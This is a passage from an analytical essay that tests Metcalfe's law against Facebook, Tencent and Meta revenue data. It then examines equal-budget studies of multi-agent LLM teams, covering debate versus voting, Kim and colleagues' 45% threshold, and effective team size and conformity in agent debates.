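The European evidence does not depend on one company's advertising sales. But it comes from a network spreading through a fairly stable population, which is the setting where theory best supports the square, so the pattern may not continue once nearly everybody is online.

### Fitting curves to revenue

In 2013 Metcalfe tested his law on Facebook, using annual revenue as the network's value, V, and monthly active users as n. The data from 2004 to 2013 fitted V = A × n² well. Two years later Zhang, Liu and Xu added Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They found that the square fitted both companies' data better than n, n log n or 2^n.

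Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, repeated the exercise with more years and more rules. For each rule, they chose the constant that brought the curve closest to the yearly revenues. They then expressed the typical error as a percentage of the gap between the lowest and highest revenue:

| Rule | Facebook 2004–2013 | Facebook 2004–2020 | Tencent 2003–2013 | Tencent 2003–2019 |
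|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 9.56% | 14.84% | 12.92% | 16.85% |
| n log n | 9.00% | 14.32% | 12.14% | 16.43% |
| n² | 2.68% | 5.65% | 1.21% | 10.91% |
| n³ | 6.45% | 2.55% | 7.56% | 8.48% |
| n⁴ | 10.31% | 6.79% | 12.69% | 7.73% |

Up to 2013, the square fits the revenues much better than its rivals do. Its constant A was also steady. For Tencent, it stayed between 6.9 and 7.5 billionths of a dollar whichever year from 2010 to 2016 the data ended. Metcalfe had conceded that A might fall as networks grew, but here it did not.

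One objection is that social networks also become more valuable when their services improve. Van Hove (2016), in *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality*, controlled for changes in quality and removed Tencent's revenue from unrelated businesses. The square was then even more clearly the best fit. *Network Effects in Facebook* reports that between 2011 and 2017 Facebook's value per user rose more than Metcalfe's law predicts.

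With later data, however, the square stops being the best fit. A cube fits Facebook's revenue better in every series that ends in 2014 or later, and the constant A for the square doubled from about 5 billionths of a dollar in 2013 to 10 billionths in 2020. Tencent's best fit moved from the square to the cube in 2017 and to the fourth power in 2019. When Zhang and Xu left out revenue unrelated to Tencent's social networks, the cube fitted best through 2019, which lowered the exponent for 2019 by one.

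Zhang and Xu suggest that the extra growth comes from the groups users can form, as Reed proposed, and that the true rule lies between n² and 2^n, but they do not derive a cube from this idea. In *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023) tried to derive the competing rules from a model that measures a network's value by its data traffic. If each member sends data at a constant rate, some conditions in the model produce the square, but none produce the cube. Wang and colleagues also note that earlier studies had used real data to confirm conflicting rules, and they doubt that more curve-fitting can settle which is right.

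### What else was growing

From 2013 to 2020, Facebook's monthly users rose from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion and its revenue from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion. Users grew 2.28-fold and revenue 10.9-fold, which implies an exponent of about 2.9. If revenue had grown with the square of users, it would have reached only $40.8 billion.

This calculation credits all the growth to the number of users. But over those seven years Facebook could also have sold more advertisements per user, charged more for each one and earned money from new products. Suppose that revenue depends on users through one of the rules and also grows by a fixed percentage a year for other reasons. Every rule can then match the 2013 and 2020 figures exactly:

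| Rule for users | Growth from users, 2013–2020 | Other growth needed per year | Projected revenue, 2023 | Projected revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2.3 times | 25% | $185 billion | $65.9 billion |
| n log n | 2.4 times | 24% | $182 billion | $65.6 billion |
| n² | 5.2 times | 11% | $142 billion | $60.3 billion |
| n³ | 11.8 times | −1% | $110 billion | $55.1 billion |
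| Actual revenue | | | $134.9 billion | $64.6 billion |

The last two columns apply each rule and its yearly growth to later user numbers. The 2023 figure starts from 2020, and the 2026 figure starts from the same quarter of 2025. The square comes closest in 2023, but n and n log n come closest in 2026. The best-fitting rule depends on the year because the "other growth" was not steady, and the totals don't show how much of it there was.

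Zhang and Xu's user counts are also a problem. Their Facebook figure covers Facebook and Messenger, while the company's revenue also includes Instagram and WhatsApp. For Tencent, they add QQ's users to WeChat's, so anyone who uses both is counted twice. The 2019 total was 1.89 billion, more than the population of China, where the vast majority of the users are. Squaring that total treats one person's QQ and WeChat accounts as two people who could connect.

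Tencent's users fell from 1.91 billion in 2018 to 1.89 billion in 2019, while its revenue rose 19%, from $45.46 billion to $54.08 billion. If revenue were proportional to the number of users raised to any positive power, it would have fallen. Zhang and Xu suggest that each user had begun to create more value, or that Tencent was turning more of that value into revenue. Both explanations are reasonable, but either could apply equally well to the years when users and revenue rose together.

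### Meta's figures since 2020

Facebook's parent company, Meta (2023), reported that monthly Facebook users rose 2% in 2022 while revenue fell 1%. It showed 18% more advertisements, but the average price fell 16%. No positive exponent fits a rise in users and a fall in revenue. Without the stronger dollar, however, revenue would have risen 4%, which implies an exponent of about 2 and fits Metcalfe's law.

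Facebook reached 3.07 billion monthly users in 2023, and its parent's revenue rose 16% that year, according to Meta (2024). Statista noted that the company then stopped publishing Facebook's user numbers and reported advertising measures instead. Meta still reports how many people use at least one of its apps each day, which it put at 3.58 billion for December 2025 (Meta, 2026). The revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026 comes from Meta's latest quarterly results (2026), and the number of daily users for that quarter comes from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

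| Period | Measure of users | Growth in users | Growth in revenue | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2020 | Facebook, monthly | 128% | 992% | 2.9 |
| 2020 to 2023 | Facebook, monthly | 10% | 57% | 4.9 |
| 2024 to 2025 | All apps, daily | 7% | 22% | 3.0 |
| Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | All apps, daily | 3% | 26% | 8.3 |

An exponent of 8.3 would mean that doubling the number of users multiplies revenue by more than 300. The more likely explanation is that user growth has slowed while revenue keeps growing for other reasons. If users grow at a rate r, revenue gains an additional g a year from other causes, and the true exponent is b, then the implied exponent is roughly

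b + g/r

Suppose b is 1 and g is 20% a year. The implied exponent is 2 when users grow by 20% a year, 3 when they grow by 10%, and 7.7 when they grow by 3%. As user growth approaches zero, the implied exponent rises without limit, although the effect of an additional user has not changed.

Most of Meta's revenue growth came from showing each user more advertisements at higher prices. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported 3% more daily users than a year earlier, 14% more advertisements shown and a 12% higher average price. Each user therefore saw about 11% more advertisements. Together, the increases in users, advertisements per user and price multiply to about 28%, which matches the growth in revenue. If revenue grew with the square of the number of users, 3% more users would have raised revenue per user by 3%, but it rose by about 24%.

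Zhang and Xu also tested two smaller social networks. For LinkedIn, n log n fitted best in the four-year windows ending by 2017, and the square fitted best in later ones. For Weibo, a Chinese network, the same change came a year earlier. Zhang and Xu think both networks were still too small to show a cube. If users were the only influence on revenue, the upward drift in the exponent would support Reed's formula over Odlyzko and Tilly's, because Reed's implies an exponent that rises with size. But Meta's implied exponent rose from 3.0 to 8.3 while its user count barely changed, so size cannot explain that rise.

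### Costs that grow with revenue

Metcalfe's argument for critical mass depends on costs growing only in proportion to the number of users, but Zhang, Liu and Xu found that costs at Facebook and Tencent grew as the square of that number. With the later data, Zhang and Xu found that a cube fits the costs better than a square, with an error of 5.1% rather than 7.3% for Facebook and 6.9% rather than 11.8% for Tencent.

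Their formulas for Facebook are 4.20 × 10⁻¹⁸ × n³ for revenue and 2.81 × 10⁻¹⁸ × n³ for cost, so costs are 67% of revenue at any number of users. A network that followed these formulas would make a profit with ten users or a billion, so it would have no critical mass.

That conclusion is hard to believe, and it probably results from Zhang and Xu's definition of cost as revenue minus net profit. If a company keeps about a third of its revenue as profit, its costs must follow the same curve as its revenue, whatever it costs to connect another user. Other events affect costs too. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs rose 68% with 3% more users, partly because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement. Without that charge, they would still have risen 36%. These figures are poor evidence that the cost of connecting people grows with the square or cube of their number, but they do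 mean that a forecaster can't assume a large network's costs will grow only in proportion to its users.

### Does n log n do any better?

Defenders of Metcalfe's law can fairly reply that Odlyzko and Tilly's n log n rule fits these data much worse than the square does. Its error for Facebook through 2020 is 14.32%, barely better than the 14.84% for simple proportional growth, so the revenue data are not evidence for n log n.

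But the data do not refute n log n either. The comparison fits each rule with a single constant and assumes that revenue depends only on the number of users. A steeper curve will therefore usually fit better when revenue per user is rising, whatever the cause. Facebook's revenue per user rose from about $6.40 in 2013 to $30.70 in 2020. If the formula also lets revenue grow for other reasons, n log n can account for that increase too, as the projections above show.

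Van Hove's control for quality was meant to deal with this problem, but it measures quality by the company's cost per user. Since costs tend to follow revenue, the control partly uses revenue to explain revenue. When Zhang and Xu added the same control to six-year windows of the longer data, the errors fell for every rule. However, n, n log n and n² all produced some negative coefficients, which would mean that more users or a higher cost per user reduced revenue. Van Hove's support for the square therefore did not carry over to the later years.

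A curve that closely fits past data can still predict badly. Zhang, Liu and Xu fitted an S-shaped curve to Facebook's user numbers in 2015 and got an eventual peak of 1.45 billion. With data to 2020, the estimated peak rose to 3.03 billion, which Facebook passed by the end of 2023. For Tencent, the estimate fell from 2.61 billion to 2.18 billion.

Even Branwen, who defends the square, suggests that the law may be true but too dangerous to use as an overriding principle of strategy. The law's constants are small enough that a network may have to become enormous before the effect matters economically, and there are hints that very large networks become less efficient.

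### Revenue and the ability to solve problems

Even if better data confirmed the square for revenue, the square would describe what customers pay a company, not how well its users solve problems. Advertising supplied $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion in revenue in 2025, so its customers are overwhelmingly advertisers, who pay for users' attention, which users can give while watching videos alone. A discussion in which strangers identify somebody's rare disease may earn a few cents from advertisements, while a quarrel between celebrities earns thousands of dollars. Revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to users' abilities. The strong dollar reduced Meta's revenue by about $6 billion in 2022 without making its three billion users any worse at solving problems.

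Inferring capability from revenue requires a second rule. If revenue grows as n², where n is the number of members, and capability grows as revenue to the power k, then capability grows as n^(2k). Capability therefore grows as n² if k = 1, in proportion to n if k = 0.5, and not at all if k = 0. None of the studies of Facebook and Tencent estimates k, because none measures what users can accomplish together. Qian and Liu skipped this step when they applied their LinkedIn coefficient to a national economy.

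Revenue from AI agents can also grow without a matching gain in capability. A company that rents out agents earns more when its customers run twice as many, even if the additional agents only repeat work the others have already done. To find out how capability grows with the number of agents, researchers have to give teams of different sizes the same tasks and count how many each team completes.

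## Whether a team of AI agents beats one agent with the same computing budget

Researchers who compare a team of agents with a single agent have to control how much computing each uses. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds call the underlying model 15 times, while a single agent that gives one answer calls it once. If the five do better, the discussion may have helped, or the model may have had more chances to get the answer right.

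A team of agents can use much more computing than a single agent. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system for a 15-fold increase in token use. Tran and Kiela (2026) write in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that Anthropic itself argued that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from the additional computing.

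In an equal-budget comparison, the single agent gets as much computing as the team. It can use this to think for longer, or to answer the question many times and return the most common answer. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent. The majority of 15 answers is then right 79% of the time, without any messages between agents.

### Discussion compared with voting

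*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a useful rule for tests in which the budgets differ. To support a claim that communication helped, researchers should compare the team with an alternative that uses no communication and at least as much computing. To rule out a benefit, they need only find an alternative without communication that does as well as the team and uses no more computing.

Choi and colleagues had five agents debate questions from several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated from their results that a single attempt by one agent was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debate was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote among the five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time, and it used less computing because the agents had to write those answers before they could debate. The debate looked better than a single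 agent only because it started with five answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies for the same problem. A team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with repeated sampling instead. Most of those 53 advantages had already been small enough to be due to chance. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or some kind of matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to check claims about teams sceptically, so these averages do not describe the whole field. The nine also include the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela, so the audit does not independently confirm their findings.

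The number of possible connections does appear in *PACE*, as part of the bill. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and in every round after the first, each agent reads the latest answer from each of the others. The agents write KT answers. They also read K(K−1) answers in each later round, which is twice the number of pairs. If r is the written answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary attempt, the debate costs as much as

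KT + (T−1) × K(K−1) × r

separate attempts. With three rounds and r = 0.5, the cost grows as follows:

| Agents | Possible connections | Separate attempts for the same tokens | Attempts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 35 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 12 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10,200 | 102 |

A vote also stops improving at some point, because a model that usually makes a particular mistake will make it in most of 10,200 attempts. A debate among 100 agents could therefore still win, but only if the agents learned enough from one another to justify thousands of additional attempts.

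Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on 250 multiple-choice exam questions. The debate was right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate attempts was right 58.1% of the time and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance, but debating made the agents more likely to agree on a wrong answer. All five did so on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

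Another experiment tested debate where it should have a better chance, when each agent knows something the others don't. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All saw facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw a few of the facts that favoured the right one. The debating agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents with the same partial information, which used nearly the same number of tokens. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and one agent that read all the facts was right 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens to the debate's 23,604. The debating agents rarely shared everything they knew. A stronger model might share its facts better, but if all the facts fit into one agent's context, there is no need to split them up.

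### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested teams on longer tasks that require tools such as web search or a code editor. They compared a single agent with independent, star, all-to-all and hybrid teams. They ran these designs with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations (combinations of a model, a design and a benchmark). Many summaries still quote an earlier version with four benchmarks and 180 configurations, which they presented in a Google Research post in January 2026.

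The results depended heavily on the task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task and benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Star, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | All-to-all, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
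| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | All-to-all, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Star, −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Step-by-step planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change over all six benchmarks and all team designs was −0.3%. Without financial analysis, the average over the other five benchmarks is about −15% if every combination of benchmark and team design counts equally.

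Kim and colleagues compared records of individual runs to find out why the results for planning and finance differed so much. The planning test, PlanCraft, asks an agent to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents were unnecessary and added messages for the whole team to read.

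On a finance question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, skimmed company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another. In the team, one agent analysed news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed how the merger would affect operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end.

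These runs support the view that teams suit work that divides into separate parts. The planning result is weaker evidence against teams in general, because a good orchestrator would have given the whole crafting job to one agent, and the team would have lost only the computing used to make that decision. The fall of 39% to 70% reflects how badly these teams divided the work, and better-managed teams might lose far less.

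### How much the links contributed

The finance results are the best case for teams, but most of the gain did not require the workers to communicate. Independent agents, whose answers were joined together, raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The star, in which an orchestrator divided the work and checked the results, raised it by about 28. The orchestrator's work may explain the extra eight points.

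More links among the workers did not help with finance. The star succeeded on 63.1% of tasks, slightly more than the all-to-all team (60.9%) and the hybrid (60.4%). With three workers, the star and the all-to-all team both have three links, and the hybrid has more because some of its workers are also linked directly. Yet the all-to-all team did better than the star on web browsing and office work. Who talks to whom clearly matters in these results, but the number of links does not predict which team does best.

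Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the success rate from 19 measured features and combinations of features. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect by itself (p = 0.487), though this does not prove that the effect is zero, especially since the configurations in the equation had at most four agents. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Their performance fell between seven agents and nine, while the number of possible connections rose by 71%, from 21 to 36. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the all-to-all team peaked earlier and the star gained little beyond five agents.

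The amount of work did grow almost as fast as the square of the number of agents. Kim and colleagues estimated that the number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.72. At that rate, ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent seven. The exact exponent is doubtful because it comes from a few averages over different designs. With three agents, the total was 11.4 turns when they worked independently and 26.1 when they were all connected to each other, so the design alone can more than double the number of turns.

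### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues write that they gave single agents and teams the same maximum number of steps and the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. According to their appendix, however, a single agent could take ten steps, while three workers in an orchestrated team could each take up to three steps per round for five rounds. That allowed the team 45 steps, not counting the orchestrator's.

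In practice, independent teams also took 58% more turns than a single agent, all-to-all teams 263% more, stars 285% more and hybrids 515% more. Dividing the reported success rates by the reported successes per thousand tokens implies that teams used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. If the teams used the extra tokens to read messages, the budgets for reasoning may still have been equal, but the teams' total budgets were still larger.

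By the rule in *PACE*, the losses are more convincing than the gains, because the teams did worse on planning and software repair even though they used more computing. On finance, a single agent with 45 steps, or with three attempts and a way to choose among them, might have closed part of the gap. Kim and colleagues tested neither, so we can't tell from their finance result how much of the 80.8% gain came from organisation and how much from additional searching.

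### The 45% threshold

The study is best known for finding that additional agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because an agent that already solves most tasks leaves a team little to improve, while the team still has to do just as much coordination.

The threshold comes from two terms in the equation. One estimates the effect of more agents on a task of average difficulty, and its coefficient is 0.040. The other, with a coefficient of −0.236, lets that effect shrink as the single agent's success rate rises. If P is that success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average, the predicted effect of more agents is proportional to

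0.040 − 0.236 × P

This is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that adding agents will lower performance.

Both coefficients are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 coefficient has a p-value of 0.004 if all 260 configurations are treated as independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and p rose to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues allowed for this. They call the threshold their most robust result because the single agent's success rate remained significant as a term by itself. That term only shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too, so it does not support the threshold.

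The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks. On software repair, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a star, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and 70% in a star. But these two benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so GPT-5 nano's 5% was a single task. A model that is unlucky when tested alone will probably do better in its next test, with or without a team. Luck could therefore explain some of the apparent benefit for weak models and some of the apparent harm for strong ones.

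Averages for whole benchmarks fit the threshold less well. Single agents scored below 45% on command-line tasks, yet three of the four team designs did worse. On office work, single agents scored far above 45%, but all-to-all teams still did slightly better. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

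The equation explains about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The earlier version of the study reported an R² of 0.513 with four benchmarks, so the equation predicted less well once there were more kinds of task. But it picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. That makes it more useful for choosing a design on a familiar kind of task than for predicting how well a team will do on a new one.

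### Tests with equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela controlled the budget more directly by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's river. The agents had no tools.

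They tried five team designs with four models. In one, a planner split the question into steps for successive agents. Another was a debate between two agents, and a third had several agents answer separately and a judge choose among their answers. The average scores were:

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Successive steps | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
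| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. At every larger limit, the single agent had the best average, though by 10,000 tokens its lead over most teams was less than a percentage point. It also used far fewer of its permitted tokens than the teams did. Under the rule in *PACE*, this lower usage strengthens the evidence that the teams gained nothing from communicating on these questions.

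Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. A message that an agent writes based on a text cannot contain more information about the answer than the text itself. If a summary omits the director's birthplace, another agent cannot recover it from the summary. An ideal reader with the full text therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader with only the messages.

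Real models are not ideal readers, and the theorem allows a team to do better when a single agent handles its material badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the text with random words. With 30% replaced, the single agent did better than the team that worked in successive steps. With 50% replaced the gap narrowed, and with 70% the team was clearly ahead. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept its lead. The theorem also assumes that a single agent can see everything, so it does not cover document sets too long for one context window or tasks where agents collect new information with tools.

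Single agents and teams also tended to fail on different questions. In a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, only the single agent answered 124 correctly, and only the team answered another 72 correctly. The single agent was right on 33% overall and the team on 29%, but always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised the score to 39%. The team's reasoning covered more possibilities, while the single agent's stayed closer to the question. Running both takes more computing than running either alone, so a fair test of the combination should also give a single agent a second attempt.

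### Other tasks and newer models

Tests that use factual questions may put teams at a disadvantage. *CuriousTogether* (2026) compares scores per thousand tokens and finds that a single agent is the most efficient at factual reasoning, but teams are more efficient at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. The most efficient teams were often made up entirely of "curious" agents, so the agents' characters may explain part of the teams' advantage.

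Programming seems harder to share. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Yang blames a lack of social intelligence, not a lack of coding skill. Two agents have only one possible connection, so the problem begins well before there are many connections. If Yang is right about the cause, training agents to divide work and report progress could remove much of the loss.

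The main experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela used models from 2025, and it is an open question whether teams of the much stronger models of late 2026 would beat a single agent with the same number of tokens. Better models could help a single agent more, because they make better use of long contexts, or help teams more, because they write clearer messages and divide work more sensibly.

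Kim and colleagues' results for three slightly newer models are mixed. On web browsing, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team, but with 100 tasks that difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Teams of these two models whose agents worked independently reached only 40% and 36%, so communication probably helped. Picking the best of four designs after seeing the scores exaggerates the gains somewhat, and these teams had the same budget advantages as the other teams. Still, the two Gemini results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stronger models gain less from teams.

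Time matters as well as tokens. If three agents each spend ten minutes researching a different company, they finish in ten minutes plus the time to combine their reports, while one agent needs half an hour. A customer in a hurry may prefer the team even if it uses more tokens and its report is no better.

The size of the budget can also change the result. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens improved the single agent's average by only 0.8 percentage points. A team of agents that each sent a separate answer to a judge gained 8.7 points and almost caught up. With 100,000 tokens the team might have overtaken the single agent, which seems to run out of useful ways to use more tokens. But the agents on that team never exchanged messages, and each needed only one link, to the judge, so even a win for this design would not support counting pairs.

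## How many of the agents in a team add anything independent

A team whose members answer separately and then vote gains from its size only if the members tend to make different mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, restated in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), covers the favourable case, in which an odd number of equally able voters choose between two options and none influences or shares errors with the others. If each voter is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as more voters join. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. For fourteen AI advisers of the same ability, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) puts the majority's chance of being right at 93.8%, or 84.5% when the advisers split eight to six.

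When agents share errors, adding more of them can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose that half of the questions are easy, and each agent gets 95% of them right. The other half contain a trap, and each agent gets only 45% of those right. Each agent is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right 69% of the time and a majority of 101 only 58%, because a larger group is more likely to vote for the wrong answer on the trap questions. The agents' errors coincide even though they never exchange messages, because the same questions mislead all of them.

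### Effective team size

A formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling measures how much of a team is redundant. Score each agent 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let v be the variance of that score. The sum of N scores has a variance of Nv from the individual agents, plus 2ρv for each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs, where ρ is the correlation between two agents' scores. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the team's average score:

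(v/N) × (1 + (N−1)ρ)

A team of N_eff fully independent agents would have an average with variance v/N_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective team size:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N−1)ρ)

As N grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. In the derivation, the number of possible connections counts the pairs of agents that can repeat each other's mistakes.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling |
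|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 23.3 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

In the example with trap questions, ρ is about 0.30. Going from 9 agents to 101 raises the effective team size from 2.7 to 3.3 but lowers the majority's accuracy from 69% to 58%. A larger team can therefore collect slightly more independent evidence and still give worse answers.

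### Thirty agents in a debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how effective team size changes as a team grows. They named the effect after Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiments. Their teams had 1 to 30 members, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The agents answered four-choice questions from MMLU-Hard, which covers subjects such as college physics and formal logic, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They also solved arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard, where the answer could be any whole number.

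Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read all the other agents' latest answers and reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it read only its own previous response, presented as if another agent had written it. In the placebo condition, it read other agents' responses to unrelated questions. The first-round answers served as a baseline with no communication or revision.

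Bertalanič and Fortuna then measured how varied each team's answers were. On their scale, thirty agents that all agree count as one, thirty that split evenly between two answers count as two, and thirty that all differ count as thirty. They worked out the value of ρ that would give the same effective team size, and modelled how it changes with the number of agents:

ρ = c × N^(−β)

Here c sets the overall strength of the correlation, and β, which is unrelated to the β in Gunther's equation, sets how quickly the correlation fades as agents join. If β is 0, the correlation never fades and effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, effective team size eventually grows as N^β/c, without limit but more and more slowly. With β at 0.25, doubling the effective team size takes sixteen times as many agents. Effective team size grows in proportion to N only if β is 1 or more.

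For debates on MMLU-Hard, the best fit was c = 0.85 and β = 0. Thirty agents are then equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.85), or about 1.2 independent agents, and three are equivalent to 1.1. Going from three agents to thirty raises the number of possible connections from 3 to 435 but raises the effective team size by only about 5%.

On arithmetic, debating teams levelled off near 1.8. Self-correcting teams reached 6.1 and teams that read irrelevant text 6.4, with β at about 0.25 in both cases. But the much greater variety barely changed the accuracy of the team's final vote:

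| Questions | One agent, one attempt | 30 debating agents | Effective size | 30 self-correcting agents | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 57.9% | 1.12 | 58.7% | 1.21 |
| GPQA | 30.3% | 31.8% | 1.15 | 31.3% | 1.29 |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 26.4% | 1.79 | 28.2% | 6.10 |

Debate seems to have more than doubled accuracy on arithmetic compared with a single attempt. But agents that reread their own work did at least as well, so the gain came from revising answers rather than from reading what other agents wrote. Any differences between debate and self-correction could be due to chance. The prompt also asked for the final answer before the reasoning, which probably made first attempts worse and left more errors to fix in revision.

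In a companion study, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), the same model gave its reasoning before its answer. A single attempt solved 25.6% of the arithmetic problems, ten debating agents solved 58.8%, and ten self-correcting agents solved 61.0%. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six main combinations of model and task, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate scored higher, 90% to 87%, in an extra test of only 100 MMLU-Hard questions with a model that reasons at length.

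### Why communication makes answers converge

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the ceiling with a model of conformity. Suppose that most of a team already favours one answer. An agent that disagrees reads k colleagues, nearly all of whom favour that answer, and each has a probability a of winning it over. The agent resists all of them with probability (1−a)^k. After τ rounds, the share of the original disagreement that remains is roughly

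(1−a)^(kτ)

The remaining disagreement depends on k and τ only through their product. If a is 5%, reading four colleagues in each of three rounds leaves 54% of the disagreement, and so does reading two colleagues in each of six rounds. A team with fewer links therefore converges just as far if it talks for longer. The expression does not include team size, so if each agent reads four colleagues, a team of thirty should end up agreeing about as much as a team of ten, and ρ does not fall as agents join.

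The prediction held fairly well. On arithmetic with ten agents, the two schedules in this example gave agreement scores of 0.66 and 0.69 (1 means full agreement). It held less well when agents had only one round of discussion or started far apart. On MMLU-Hard, schedules with a product of 4 gave scores from 0.86 to 0.97.

Convergence can help or hurt accuracy, because an agent can adopt a right answer as well as a wrong one. In arithmetic debates among ten agents, 8.8% of agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one and 0.5% moved from right to wrong. But on MMLU-Hard, agents with the right answer gave it up 60% of the time when the majority was wrong. Debate also makes agreement a less useful sign of accuracy. On GPQA, thirty debating agents were unanimously wrong on 48% of questions, compared with 35% for self-correcting agents and 11% for agents that read irrelevant text.

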